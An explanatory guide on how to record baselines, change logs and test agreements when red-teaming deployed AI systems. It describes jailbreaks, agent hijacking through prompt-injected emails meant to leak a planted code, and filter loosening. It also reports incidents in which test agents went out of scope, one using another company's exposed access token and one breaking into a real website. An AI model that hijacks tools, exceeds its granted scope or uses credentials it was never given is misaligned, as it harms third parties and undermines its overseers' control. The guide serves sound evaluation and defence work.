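# Reporting changes made to AI systems during security evaluations and red-teaming

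## What a security test of an AI system measures, and why changes matter

A security test of an AI system is an organised attempt to find out how someone could make the system fail. Much of this work is called red-teaming, which *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) defines as systematic attempts to make a model act against its developer's goals or policy. The developer is the company that builds or runs the system and can change it. The evaluator is the person or body that runs the test. Some evaluators work for the developer, others for government institutes or outside firms.

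Security tests tend to change the system being tested. Developers turn off some protections so that evaluators can see what lies behind them, tighten others for the test, and fix flaws as they are reported. After a few weeks, the system may differ from the one the evaluators started with, and either version may differ from the one the public uses. A finding is of little use unless the reader knows which version it describes.

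### The parts of a deployed assistant

A hypothetical online pharmacy's website has a chat assistant that answers questions about medicines, looks up orders and can search the web. The assistant is built around a language model. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, describes the model as the trained artefact, meaning a neural network with its architecture and its weights, which are the numbers set by training. The pharmacy rents the model from an AI company and can switch to a newer version in an afternoon.

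Several other things determine what a customer gets. A system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, restricts the assistant to pharmacy business. An input filter checks the customer's message before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the reply before the customer sees it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, describes such filters as machine-learning models that check data against the application's policies. Many filters score each message and block it if the score reaches a set threshold. What the customer gets also depends on the assistant's tools (the order lookup and the web search), the network access that determines which sites and internal computers those tools can reach, and the account rules under which the pharmacy bans customers who keep asking for forbidden things.

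The system's configuration is all of these parts at a given time. The pharmacy and its supplier can change most of them one at a time, with no sign on the customer's screen.

The effect of a filter and its thresholds can be large. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compares a language model on its own with the same model behind a scoring filter, Jev. On its own the model gave 774 answers and 196 refusals. The experimenters then worked out what a tiered gate would do: block any prompt that scores 0.90 or more, pass any prompt below 0.30 straight to the model, and in between let the model write an answer and check that. Of the 774 answers, 481 would never have existed, 79 would have gone to review, and 214 would have reached the user without review. Nobody had touched the model. (Whether each block was deserved is a separate matter, since filters stop harmless questions too.)

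Normal operation is the configuration that ordinary users get when no test is under way, and a system may have more than one such configuration. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google's cloud platform offers customers five filter threshold settings across four categories of harmful content. It also runs its own classifier for suspected child abuse images on what users send to Anthropic's models there, in addition to Anthropic's own filtering. Two businesses can therefore rent what looks like the same model but run different systems. This is why GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report on safeguards for each major deployment configuration instead of once per model.

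A safeguard stack is the set of layers that stop misuse or attack: refusals trained into the model, filters, monitoring of use, and account bans. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) uses the term defence-in-depth for combining layers so that the failure of one does less damage. But layers make test results harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues point out that a strong safeguard may hide a weak one, and that two safeguards that catch and miss the same things may work no better together than one alone. They also cite surveys of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which tested the model without the setting in which people use it.

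### Four questions that a test can answer

The term "security test" covers at least four kinds of work, and a good result in one is not evidence of a good result in another.

A capability test measures what the model could do for somebody if no safeguard stood in the way. For the pharmacy's model, it would test whether the model could explain how to make a dangerous drug from cold medicine once its refusals were removed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this a maximal capability evaluation in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. It is meant to find the upper bound of the risk and so show which protections the developer needs. Evaluators often run it on a "helpful-only" model, a variant without the training that makes the public version refuse.

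A safeguard test measures how well the safeguards hold against an attacker. The pharmacy would use one to learn whether a persistent, dishonest customer can talk the assistant past its refusals and filters. A method for doing this is called a jailbreak. Evaluators look above all for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly all requests of a forbidden kind, because an attacker who has one doesn't need a new method for each request. Evaluators can attack all the safeguards together or a single layer. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the British government's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute, accepts both kinds of evidence. Unlike running a fixed list of questions, safeguard testing is adversarial. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, excludes safeguard testing from the scope of its best-practice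 document for automated evaluations.

Product security tests look for flaws in the software around the model. For example, a customer of the pharmacy might be able to open a stranger's order by changing one digit in a web address. The model may play no part in such a flaw, but software flaws can combine with weaknesses in the model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. CAISI at first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker. They became exploitable when its testers combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which hostile text in the material an agent reads takes over its behaviour. The combined attack worked about half of the time. An evaluator who examined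 only the software or only the model could have missed it.

The remaining question is whether an intruder can break into the company's infrastructure, for instance to steal the model's weights. Developers treat this as a separate problem. The safety policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit evaluator METR, prescribe security for model weights alongside mitigations for the deployed model. The AI Security Institute's principles for safeguard evaluation do not cover protection against model theft. A report that a chatbot resisted every jailbreak therefore does not show whether the servers storing its weights are secure.

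How much a change matters depends on the kind of test. Removing the model's refusals is normal preparation for a capability test, but it would ruin a test of the full safeguard stack. A patch to the pharmacy's order page doesn't affect the capability result.

### Four kinds of change

Loosening means switching off or weakening a safeguard so that evaluators can test what lies behind it. Temporary hardening means that the developer adds or tightens a protection before or during a test and removes it afterwards, or intends to. A fix removes or reduces a flaw and is meant to last. Evaluators also change their own methods, such as the attacks they use, the number of attempts they allow themselves, or the rule for counting an attempt as a success.

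| Change | Direction | Intended duration | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosening | Weaker protection | The test, or part of it | The developer, often at the evaluator's request |
| Temporary hardening | Stronger protection | The test, and perhaps some days on either side | The developer |
| Fix | Stronger protection against a particular flaw | Permanent | The developer |
| Change to the evaluator's own setup | None in the system; the measured result can move either way | As long as the evaluator keeps it | The evaluator |

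The duration column records how long the pharmacy intends to keep a change, which may differ from how long the change lasts. If the pharmacy tightens a filter for the test and forgets to relax it, the tighter filter becomes part of normal operation. If it withdraws a fix a week later because honest customers complain, the fix turns out to be temporary. An outsider who sees only that an attack stopped working can't tell a fix from temporary hardening.

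Changes on the evaluator's side are easy to overlook because the system stays the same. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the existing set of hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. When CAISI tried new attacks made for the upgraded model, the measured attack success rate "increased dramatically". Someone who saw only the upgraded model's two success rates might conclude that the model had become less secure, when the attacks had improved.

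The reported failure rate also depends on which attacks the evaluator tries. Wang and colleagues observe that a team that makes one brilliant jailbreak and stops will report a failure rate of 100 per cent, while a team that adds 99 useless attempts will report 1 per cent for the same model with the same weakness.

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) measured how much such choices can change results. The study ran three open models through five benchmarks and varied only what an evaluator controls: the prompt template, the sampling settings, the number of worked examples and the scoring method. On XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated refusal, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared among 48 combinations of these settings. The models were small and the study included no jailbreak tests, so it bears on safeguard testing only by analogy. Still, it is a good reason to record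 the evaluator's settings as carefully as the developer's.

A change log is a dated list of every change to the system or the test setup, tied to the attempts made before and after it. After a fix, the log should also distinguish a replay, which runs the known successful attack again, from a retest, in which evaluators search again for attacks on the changed system and may adapt to the fix. A replayed attack can fail because the developer has blocked one particular wording, even though the underlying weakness remains.

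### Why a result belongs to one configuration

The AI Security Institute writes in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that an independent evaluation can provide a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, but it considers the science too young for evaluations to certify that a system is safe. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) notes that the version testers receive can affect what they find. Testing an early model without mitigations helps to reveal new capabilities but would not necessarily expose gaps in the mitigations the developer plans to add. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to repeat safeguard evaluations when the mitigations change, or when the model undergoes further training, gains a new tool, or becomes part of a broader system.

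Applying a test result to daily use requires knowing what daily use looked like. The baseline is a dated record of normal operation, made before the test begins. (The AI Security Institute also uses "baseline" in a different sense, for the scores of humans or other models with which it compares a result.) Without a baseline, two opposite errors are hard to avoid.

One mistake is to treat a hardened system's test result as a measure of its everyday security. Suppose the pharmacy's input filter normally blocks messages at a score of 0.90, but the pharmacy lowers the threshold to 0.50 for the week of the test. The filter now stops far more attacks, but it also blocks many customers with honest questions about doses, so the pharmacy returns to 0.90 the following Monday. Of the evaluators' 200 attempts, 4 succeeded, but 30 would have succeeded at the usual threshold. A report that gives the failure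 rate as 2 per cent is correct for the week of the test, but the rate in every other week is 15 per cent. This can happen without any intent to deceive, if a nervous manager lowers the threshold and nobody records the change.

The opposite error is to treat a result obtained with safeguards loosened as a measure of the risk in normal operation. Suppose the pharmacy switches off its account bans so that the evaluators can work without interruption, and they find a universal jailbreak on the 480th attempt. In normal operation, a ban would have closed their account on the 20th. A headline saying that any customer can get drug recipes from the assistant would be unfair to the pharmacy. OpenAI makes this point about its work with the British institute, whose testers had account bans disabled and had information that the public lacks. It writes that real attackers would not have these conditions.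 It adds that, towards the end of the work, finding a universal attack on the full moderation stack triggered so many flags that monitoring would likely have caught a malicious user before they succeeded.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in that reading, and the reading has limits. The flags that OpenAI describes arose while the testers were developing their attacks. Someone who obtains a finished attack can skip that stage, and a customer with many new accounts can spread the work across them. A result obtained with a safeguard turned off is therefore evidence of a real weakness behind that safeguard, but how exposed the weakness is in normal operation is unknown until someone tests with the safeguard back on.

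### Why nobody can simply forbid changes

Barring changes to a system until the test is over would often be irresponsible if the system has live users, even though changes complicate the test. An attacker may find the same flaws as the evaluators, and customers are exposed to harm until the flaws are fixed. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. Fixing flaws is also much of the reason for testing. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) points to concrete security improvements as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations.

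Wang and colleagues count rapid patching among a system's defences, because a developer with good monitoring can fix a newly discovered vulnerability before many people exploit it. A test that forbids patching therefore measures the system without one of its defences, which is itself a sort of loosening.

Some tests also require the developer to change the system first. The AI Security Institute's needs include a helpful-only model, the deployed version alongside it, and the ability to turn safeguards on and off. If every safeguard is active, an evaluator may spend the whole test trying to get past the outermost one and learn nothing about the rest. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, asks for a model as close as possible to its deployment configuration and one without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which configurations it had for each evaluation.

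The evaluator and the developer can agree beforehand to freeze a separate copy of the system for the test while the developer keeps fixing the live one. After the first fix, the tested copy differs from the system customers use.

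## Before the test: recording normal operation and agreeing rules for changes

An evaluator can tell how far a tested copy differs from the system customers use only if someone recorded that system first. Before the first attack, the evaluator and the developer therefore need to record normal operation and agree who may change what during the test. Both are harder to do later, because logs expire and after a bad result a developer has a reason to remember its usual settings as stricter than they were.

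### Making the baseline

The baseline starts with a list of the system's components. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluation reports state the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, its safeguards and its harness. The harness is the software around the model that connects it to tools, keeps track of earlier steps and retries failed actions. For a security test, the baseline also needs to include the filter thresholds, network access and account rules, because an attacker encounters all of them.

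One model name can cover several versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, uses comparison scores from the latest versions of older models, and these may differ slightly from the scores published at launch. The pharmacy should therefore record the dated version that its supplier is running. Each configuration gets a short identifier, such as W1 for the website, tied to a saved copy of its settings. A hash, which is a short string computed from the settings file, helps detect changes because it comes out differently if anyone alters a single character. Any change, however small, requires a new identifier (W2), and the change log records the identifier for every attempt.

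The evaluator should take the settings from production records: the deployment history, the saved versions of the system prompt, the filter's log of scores and decisions, and the list of account bans. The developer's description can show where to look, but people tend to describe the system they meant to build. Suppose the pharmacy's manager says that the input filter blocks messages at a score of 0.90. The evaluator reads the filter's log for the 30 days before the test and finds nine days on which it blocked messages scoring as low as 0.80, because someone had tightened it after a newspaper story about painkillers. The evaluator also finds no output-filter entries from the phone app. The manager, who knew the website well but had never looked at the app, had answered honestly.

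Thirty days is a provisional length for the recording period. The period should be long enough to cover the developer's usual update cycle, and part of it should fall before the developer knew about the test. If the pharmacy agreed to the test in March and the test starts in June, the records for May may come from a system that the staff have already tidied up. Comparing them with a few days of records from February would make that visible.

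Evaluators of AI systems often can't get such records. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe the information outside evaluators receive as limited and often unverifiable. They propose three levels of access, AL1 to AL3. The developer discloses the system prompt and the model's tools and permissions at AL1, but filter thresholds only at AL2 or above. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, adopt the same three levels but put the system prompt at AL2 and the full deployment settings at AL3. An agreement that promises "AL1 access" therefore includes the system prompt under the first paper's definition, but perhaps only basic documentation under the second's. It is safer for the agreement to list the required records by name.

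The baseline should also record the evaluator's own setup, including the computing budget. OpenAI's playbook cites a test by the AI Security Institute in which a model attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

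Evaluators need to check some settings as well as record them. In one exercise, Irregular, a firm that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access. A mistake in the test environment had left them connected, according to OpenAI's 4 August statement on outside cyber evaluations (OpenAI, 2026). A target's invented name happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site. Evaluators can catch this sort of mistake by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before the models start.

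An evaluator can check the version that the developer hands over by sending it a few dozen messages whose outcome on the live system is already known, and comparing what gets blocked. After the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. The institute couldn't verify that the final configuration worked, because the version OpenAI then provided had a configuration issue. A short acceptance check might have revealed the problem early, though OpenAI doesn't describe the issue in enough detail to be sure.

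### Normal operation as several configurations

GPT-5.5 applies different safeguards to different users. Its cyber safeguards include two automatic monitors. A fast classifier flags anything related to cybersecurity, and a second model then sorts the reply by type of threat and blocks it if the risk is high. For most users, these monitors also restrict work that helps both attackers and defenders, such as large-scale automated searches for software flaws. OpenAI allows more of that work for members of Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for businesses and security professionals whose identity it has verified. A jailbreak rate measured on an ordinary account therefore doesn't apply to a member's account.

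Enforcement against accounts also varies by product surface, meaning where people use the model, such as a chat app or a programming interface. OpenAI expects its thresholds to keep changing. It may also move a suspicious account into a more restrictive blocking configuration, and evaluators' accounts look suspicious by design. An account that was ordinary on Monday could therefore be restricted by Wednesday, even if nobody had changed the product. The baseline should state the status of each test account, and the evaluator should check it daily.

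The pharmacy's baseline might look like this:

| Component | Website (W1) | Phone app (A1) | Pharmacists' portal (P1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier's March version | Supplier's March version | Supplier's March version |
| System prompt | Customer prompt, version 14 | Customer prompt, version 12 | Staff prompt, version 3 |
| Input filter | Blocks at 0.90 | Blocks at 0.90 | Blocks at 0.97 |
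| Output filter | On | None | On |
| Tools | Orders, web search | Orders | Orders, web search, patient records |
| Network access | Public web, order server | Order server | Public web, order server, records server |
| Account rules | Ban after 20 flagged requests | Ban after 20 flagged requests | Manager reviews flagged requests |
| Share of conversations | 81% | 17% | 2% |

Few evaluators have time to test every configuration thoroughly, so which ones they test depends on what they want to claim. They need to test W1 to describe what the typical customer sees, and A1 to describe what a determined stranger could get out of the pharmacy's assistant, since anyone can install the app and it has no output filter. Attackers go where the protection is weakest, so low traffic is not a good reason to leave a configuration out. P1 matters because of what a thief could do with a pharmacist's password.

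The older rules for cloud services follow similar reasoning. FedRAMP (2022), the US government programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, has testers check whether a customer can break into the provider's management systems. The testers must use the highest permissions any customer can hold.

To reduce testing, developers use results from one configuration as evidence about another. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model with a setting that uses more computation in parallel. It tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could change the risk or the safeguards needed. This is reasonable so long as the report marks each result taken from another configuration and explains why it should apply, but that judgement is the developer's own. Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood Research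 is sceptical of such inferences, and says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the settings tested. In the pharmacy's case, an easy precaution is to try every attack that succeeds on A1 against W1 and P1 as well.

### Freezing, test windows and continuous change

During a freeze, the developer changes nothing from the first attempt to the last. All attempts are made on the same system, so the evaluator can combine the results. Charnock and colleagues add that stable access to one version lets other people repeat the runs and stops the developer from picking out the most flattering ones.

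The longer a freeze lasts, the harder it is for a developer to maintain. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues, and most developers could freeze a system for that long. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Over such a period, Charnock and colleagues warn, an unreleased model may change so much that the tested version is too different from the one the public gets. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes a four-month assessment inside OpenAI by Apollo Research, a non-government evaluator. That assessment isn't a security test of a live product, but a company seems unlikely to freeze a live product for that long.

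Scheduled windows for changes shorten the wait for fixes. For example, the system stays unchanged from Monday to Thursday, the developer makes its changes on Friday, and testing resumes the next week on a configuration with a new identifier. NPR reports that Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a similar cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a release. FedRAMP already requires a schedule with the start, end and content of each test period, so windows need little new paperwork. Their weakness is that a flaw found on Monday morning stays open until Friday, which is far too long for a leak of patient records.

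Letting the developer change the system at any time, with every attempt labelled, protects users best. It also lets the evaluator see how quickly the developer responds to an attack. But it splits the evidence into small pieces. Suppose the evaluators make 200 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a rough upper limit on *p*, the highest success rate that the clean result still leaves open:

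- 200 attempts on one frozen configuration leave open a rate of up to about 1.5 per cent.
- 50 attempts in each of four windows leave open up to about 6 per cent for each configuration.
- 25 attempts on each of eight configurations leave open up to about 11 per cent for each.

These limits are probably optimistic because red-teamers learn from one attempt to the next, so their attempts are not independent. Labelling also depends on the developer announcing each change or the evaluator having records that show it.

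Freezing the system is usually worthwhile for a test of a week or less. Change windows suit an unreleased system, because an unfixed flaw doesn't harm anyone yet. Continuous change is the fallback for a live product that the developer can't copy for testing.

### Testing a frozen copy while the live system is patched

A frozen copy gives the parties most of the benefit of a freeze without leaving customers exposed. The pharmacy duplicates W1, including its filters and account rules, for the evaluators. After the first fix, the live website becomes W2, but the copy stays at W1, so the evaluators' success rate applies to W1 throughout.

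When testing whether customers can reach the provider's management systems, FedRAMP does not accept a development or test environment in place of production, though cloud providers may prefer one. It considers such environments "rarely identical" to production, and it expects the production system to be sturdy enough to withstand the test. The same objection applies to AI systems. The pharmacy's copy contains invented orders, and no real customers are using it. If the live system catches attackers by comparing many accounts, a copy with three test accounts provides little data for that comparison.

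OpenAI has some evidence on how closely a reconstruction matches live use. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took conversations representative of recent traffic to the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, had GPT-5.5 write the last reply in each, and used automatic labels to estimate how often the replies would break OpenAI's rules. When it applied the method to GPT-5.4 Thinking itself, the rates differed from those in the production data, even though the model and the mix of conversations were the same. OpenAI acknowledges that the bias is sometimes significant, and attributes the method's imperfections partly to drift over time and partly to the difficulty of rebuilding production contexts. The exercise measured unsafe replies, not resistance to attack, so its results can't be used to quantify the error in a security test.

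Even a good copy goes out of date. By the third week, the pharmacy's live site might be at W5 after two fixes, a new system prompt for the flu season, and a newer model from the supplier. A result for W1 would then describe a system that no customer has used for two weeks. Three precautions keep this manageable. The developer compares the settings of the copy and the live system every day and sends the evaluator a list of differences. The parties decide beforehand which differences are large enough to require a new copy, and these should always include a new model version. On the last day, the evaluators try a small sample of attacks on the live system, including some that failed on the copy, to learn which results still hold. The match will still be imperfect. OpenAI argued in July 2026 that test conditions never perfectly match actual use, and that developers should follow tests with a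 limited, monitored release that they can roll back.

### Clauses for the test agreement

AI companies are still working out what such agreements should contain. In its August 2026 statement, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and handles isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and incident reporting. The statement lists these topics but does not yet set terms for them. FedRAMP's rules of engagement are more specific, but they were written for cloud services. The draft clauses below draw on both. Their time limits are suggestions for a test of about three weeks.

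> *Changes and notice.* Only the developer's named contact may authorise a change to the tested configuration. The contact gives the evaluator two working days' written notice, stating the old and new identifiers and the time of the switch. The developer either obtains the same notice from its suppliers or keeps their versions unchanged during the test. The evaluator records every change to its own tools, budget and scoring rules, but does not have to announce new attacks.

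FedRAMP requires a technical contact, with a backup, for each subsystem under test. The backup is needed because changes often go unannounced when an email goes unanswered. If the parties keep the test secret from the defending staff, the contact has to be outside that team. The evaluator is deliberately exempt from announcing new attacks in advance, because the developer could prepare for them.

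> *Emergencies.* If a flaw exposes users to serious harm, or someone is already exploiting it, the developer may change the live system at once. The developer tells the evaluator within four hours and, if it can do so safely, keeps the old configuration available on an isolated copy.

Without this exception, a quick repair like OpenAI's one-day fix to ChatGPT Agent would have to wait until the notice period ended. The evaluator has a matching duty to report urgent findings. FedRAMP's rules, for example, require testers to tell the provider's senior security staff and the government official responsible for the authorisation about critical flaws as soon as they discover them. The parties should agree on a few examples of "serious harm", or the developer can describe any inconvenient finding as an emergency.

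> *Stopping.* Either party may stop the test at any time. The evaluator must stop it if a model or a tester reaches a system outside the agreed scope, if monitoring fails, or if the running configuration no longer matches its identifier. The evaluator tells the developer within 24 hours. Testing resumes when both contacts have confirmed the configuration in writing.

An AI Security Institute evaluation that began on 25 July 2026 shows why testers should spell out the scope. The institute gave AI agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters on cyber requests. The instructions named the networks that the agents could attack but did not explain what they could do on the open internet. In 19 events, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, agents went beyond the scope of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, used an access token that another company's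 agent had left in public view. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, six days later. An agreement with a deadline for notice would probably have led the institute to tell OpenAI sooner.

> *Records.* From 30 days before the test until 30 days after it, the evaluator may read the deployment history, filter settings and account actions for every configuration tested. If the developer withholds a record, it names the record and gives the reason.

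Developers are likely to resist this clause most, and with reason, since a list of filter thresholds would be useful to an attacker. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators view such settings under monitored conditions, with access that expires and a log of what they opened. Recent agreements provide some openness. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to source code, monitoring systems and technical documentation, "based on what each evaluation needs". Yet Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that under Apollo's terms OpenAI can withhold information for technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property protection. Those grounds are broad enough to cover almost any configuration record. If the developer names what it has withheld, the evaluator can at least limit the claims that depend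 on it.

> *Unannounced changes.* If the evaluator finds a change that nobody announced, the parties use the records to establish when it was made. The evaluator treats attempts made since the last confirmed check as attempts on an unknown configuration and excludes them from the success rates until the records show which configuration was tested. The developer extends the testing period to replace the lost time. The evaluator lists the change in its report.

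The clause applies equally to accidents and tricks, because the effect on the result is the same and the evaluator usually can't tell which it was. Enforcing it is harder for evaluators of AI systems than for FedRAMP testers, because they work without a uniform set of rules and, as NPR reports, in a lopsided relationship with the companies they assess. In FedRAMP testing, an official must approve the rules of engagement before the test begins, and a provider that departs from the guidance may wait longer for its authorisation. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, do include a part on oversight and dispute resolution. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on evaluators who work inside AI companies to be open about their access and the broader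 terms of the evaluation. If those terms include the clause on unannounced changes, readers can check whether the developer kept to it.

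## During the test: keeping the change log and finding unannounced changes

To enforce a clause on unannounced changes, the evaluator needs a change log that records every announced one. The developer enters changes to the system and the evaluator enters changes to the test. Both make their entries on the day of the change, because three weeks later few people can say whether a filter was turned back on in the morning or the afternoon.

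### What goes into an entry

Suppose a company offers a mail assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads the user's inbox, summarises it and can send replies. The evaluators try to hijack it by prompt injection, with emails that contain instructions meant for the assistant. They have planted a secret code in the mailbox, and an attempt succeeds if the code reaches a server that they control. On 9 June the developer adds a rule that the user must approve every message to a new outside address. The entry might look like this:

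| Field | Entry | Reason for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 June, 14:05 to 14:20 UTC | Separates attempts made before the change from those made after it |
| Component | Rule for outgoing mail | Shows which layer to examine if results move |
| Old and new setting | No approval; now the user approves each message to a new address | Lets someone rebuild either configuration |
| Kind of change | Temporary hardening | Tells a reader whether the setting belongs to normal operation |
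| Reason | The test shares a mail server with paying customers | Separates a precaution from a reaction to a finding |
| Who made it | Platform engineer, authorised by the named contact | Gives the evaluator somebody to ask |
| Who knew | Platform team; lead evaluator from 14:00; not the people writing the attacks | People who know about a defence attack differently |
| Intended duration | Until 19 June | Sets a date for checking that the rule is gone |
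| Evidence | Hash of the settings file before and after; one live trial | Supports the entry if someone disputes it |
| Attempts before and after | Number 200 (on C1) and number 201 (on C2) | Ties the change to the results |

The log records both a start and an end time for the change because a change to a large service often reaches its servers one after another. An attempt at 14:12, between those times, could have run under either the old rule or the new one. The evaluators mark such attempts as mixed and leave them out of the success rates, along with any attempt that began on one configuration and finished on another.

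The evidence field needs the result of a live trial because a hash shows only that the settings file changed, and the running assistant may still be using the old settings. The tester can check this in a minute by asking the assistant to write to a new address and seeing whether the approval request appears.

Nobody edits an old entry. If the company decides on 15 June to keep the approval rule permanently, it adds a new entry with that date, so readers can still see what everyone believed when the evaluators made their attempts. On days without changes, the developer enters "no change", because a blank day could also mean that someone forgot to update the log.

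### Why every attempt carries an identifier

The evaluators send the same 100 hostile emails to each of four configurations, so the emails can't account for differences in the results. The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the count.

| Configuration | Settings | Kind of change | Successes in 100 attempts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
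| C0 | Filter on incoming mail is on | None (normal operation) | 24 | 17–33% |
| C1 | Filter off for the testers | Loosening | 61 | 51–70% |
| C2 | Filter on; user approves messages to new addresses | Temporary hardening | 3 | 1–8% |
| C3 | Filter on; approval rule removed; assistant can't write to an address that it found only in an email | Fix | 12 | 7–20% |

Without identifiers, the evaluators would have 100 successes in 400 attempts, or 25 per cent. This happens to be close to the result for normal operation, but it is an average over four systems and depends on how the evaluators divided their time among them. Another 200 attempts on C2, at the same success rate as the earlier attempts on C2, would lower the average to 18 per cent, though no configuration would have become safer.

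The identifiers also show which comparisons are fair. C0 and C1 differ only in the filter, so the gap between 24 and 61 is a reasonable measure of what the filter does against these emails. Going from C2 to C3, the developer made two changes at once: it removed the approval rule and installed the fix. Someone who compared only those two rows would see successes rise from 3 to 12 and might conclude that the fix had made things worse. The right comparison for the fix is C0, which has neither the approval rule nor the fix, and there the successes fall from 24 to 12. (The emails date from before the fix, so this is a replay and not a retest.)

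The attack software should automatically write the identifier into each attempt's record. Ideally, the assistant would return the identifier with each reply, because a label typed by the evaluator records only what the evaluator believes.

### The model from medicine

Medical researchers have had rules for this kind of record for longer. CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials first published in 1996, includes an item for important changes to the methods after a trial has begun, with reasons. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items for trials of AI, known together as CONSORT-AI. One of them covers which version of the algorithm the trial used. According to the explanation of that item, researchers should also report whether the version changed during the trial,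 what changed and why.

CONSORT-AI discusses systems that keep learning from new data but leaves them out of its guidelines because health care had no tangible examples at the time. It warns that even incremental software changes, including unintentional ones, could seriously affect safety, and asks for such changes to be documented by version.

DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline, covers an earlier stage, the small live trials of AI tools that advise clinicians. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its item on modifications. Under that item, researchers should report any changes to the AI system or its hardware platform during the study, with the timing, the rationale and "any changes in outcomes observed after each of them". The outcomes matter most for a security log. If the log listed changes without the counts before and after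 each one, the mail assistant's evaluators would still have only their 25 per cent figure.

Researchers have been slow to follow these rules. Gupta, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, found six studies of such tools in clinical use. The median study reported 3.5 of DECIDE-AI's 17 AI-specific items, with the middle half between 2.25 and 6.25. The scoring was strict, since a study got credit for an item only if it met every part of it, and many of the studies came out before the guideline existed. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues found that 19 glaucoma studies reported an average of 30.3 per cent of the AI-specific points. The item on modifications was not among those reported by all 19 studies or those reported by none, which implies that some studies reported changes and others didn't. The others may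 have had no changes to describe, but unless a study says so, readers can't tell whether it left changes out.

Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, reviewed 74 reports of medical trials, all but one of them on language models. Only 17 reports (23 per cent) fully met the CONSORT-AI item on versions. To meet it fully, a report had to answer several questions, including whether the version changed during the trial, so many of the others probably named a model and gave no more detail. Reports that cited CONSORT-AI did no better on this item than the rest, but there were only nine of them.

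Even an exact version number would not have fully identified the system being tested. Ko and colleagues point out that a product may combine a base model with document search and fixed instructions, and that the web version of a chatbot can behave differently from the same model reached through a programming interface. Only 20 of the 74 reports included the system prompt. Sampling settings can also change the results. The review cites a simulation in which GPT-4o diagnosed four emergency cases 250 times each at five settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of replies. With examination data included, the accuracy of its leading diagnosis fell from 100 per cent at temperature 0 to 89.4 per cent at temperature 1. An evaluator who upgrades a software library and inherits a new default temperature has therefore changed the test, and the log needs an entry for it.

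### Catching changes that nobody announced

Ko and colleagues also note that companies update many commercial models often and without publishing a list of changes. The mail assistant's developer may be a customer of such a company and learn of an update no sooner than the evaluators do. So the evaluators need a way to notice changes without being told.

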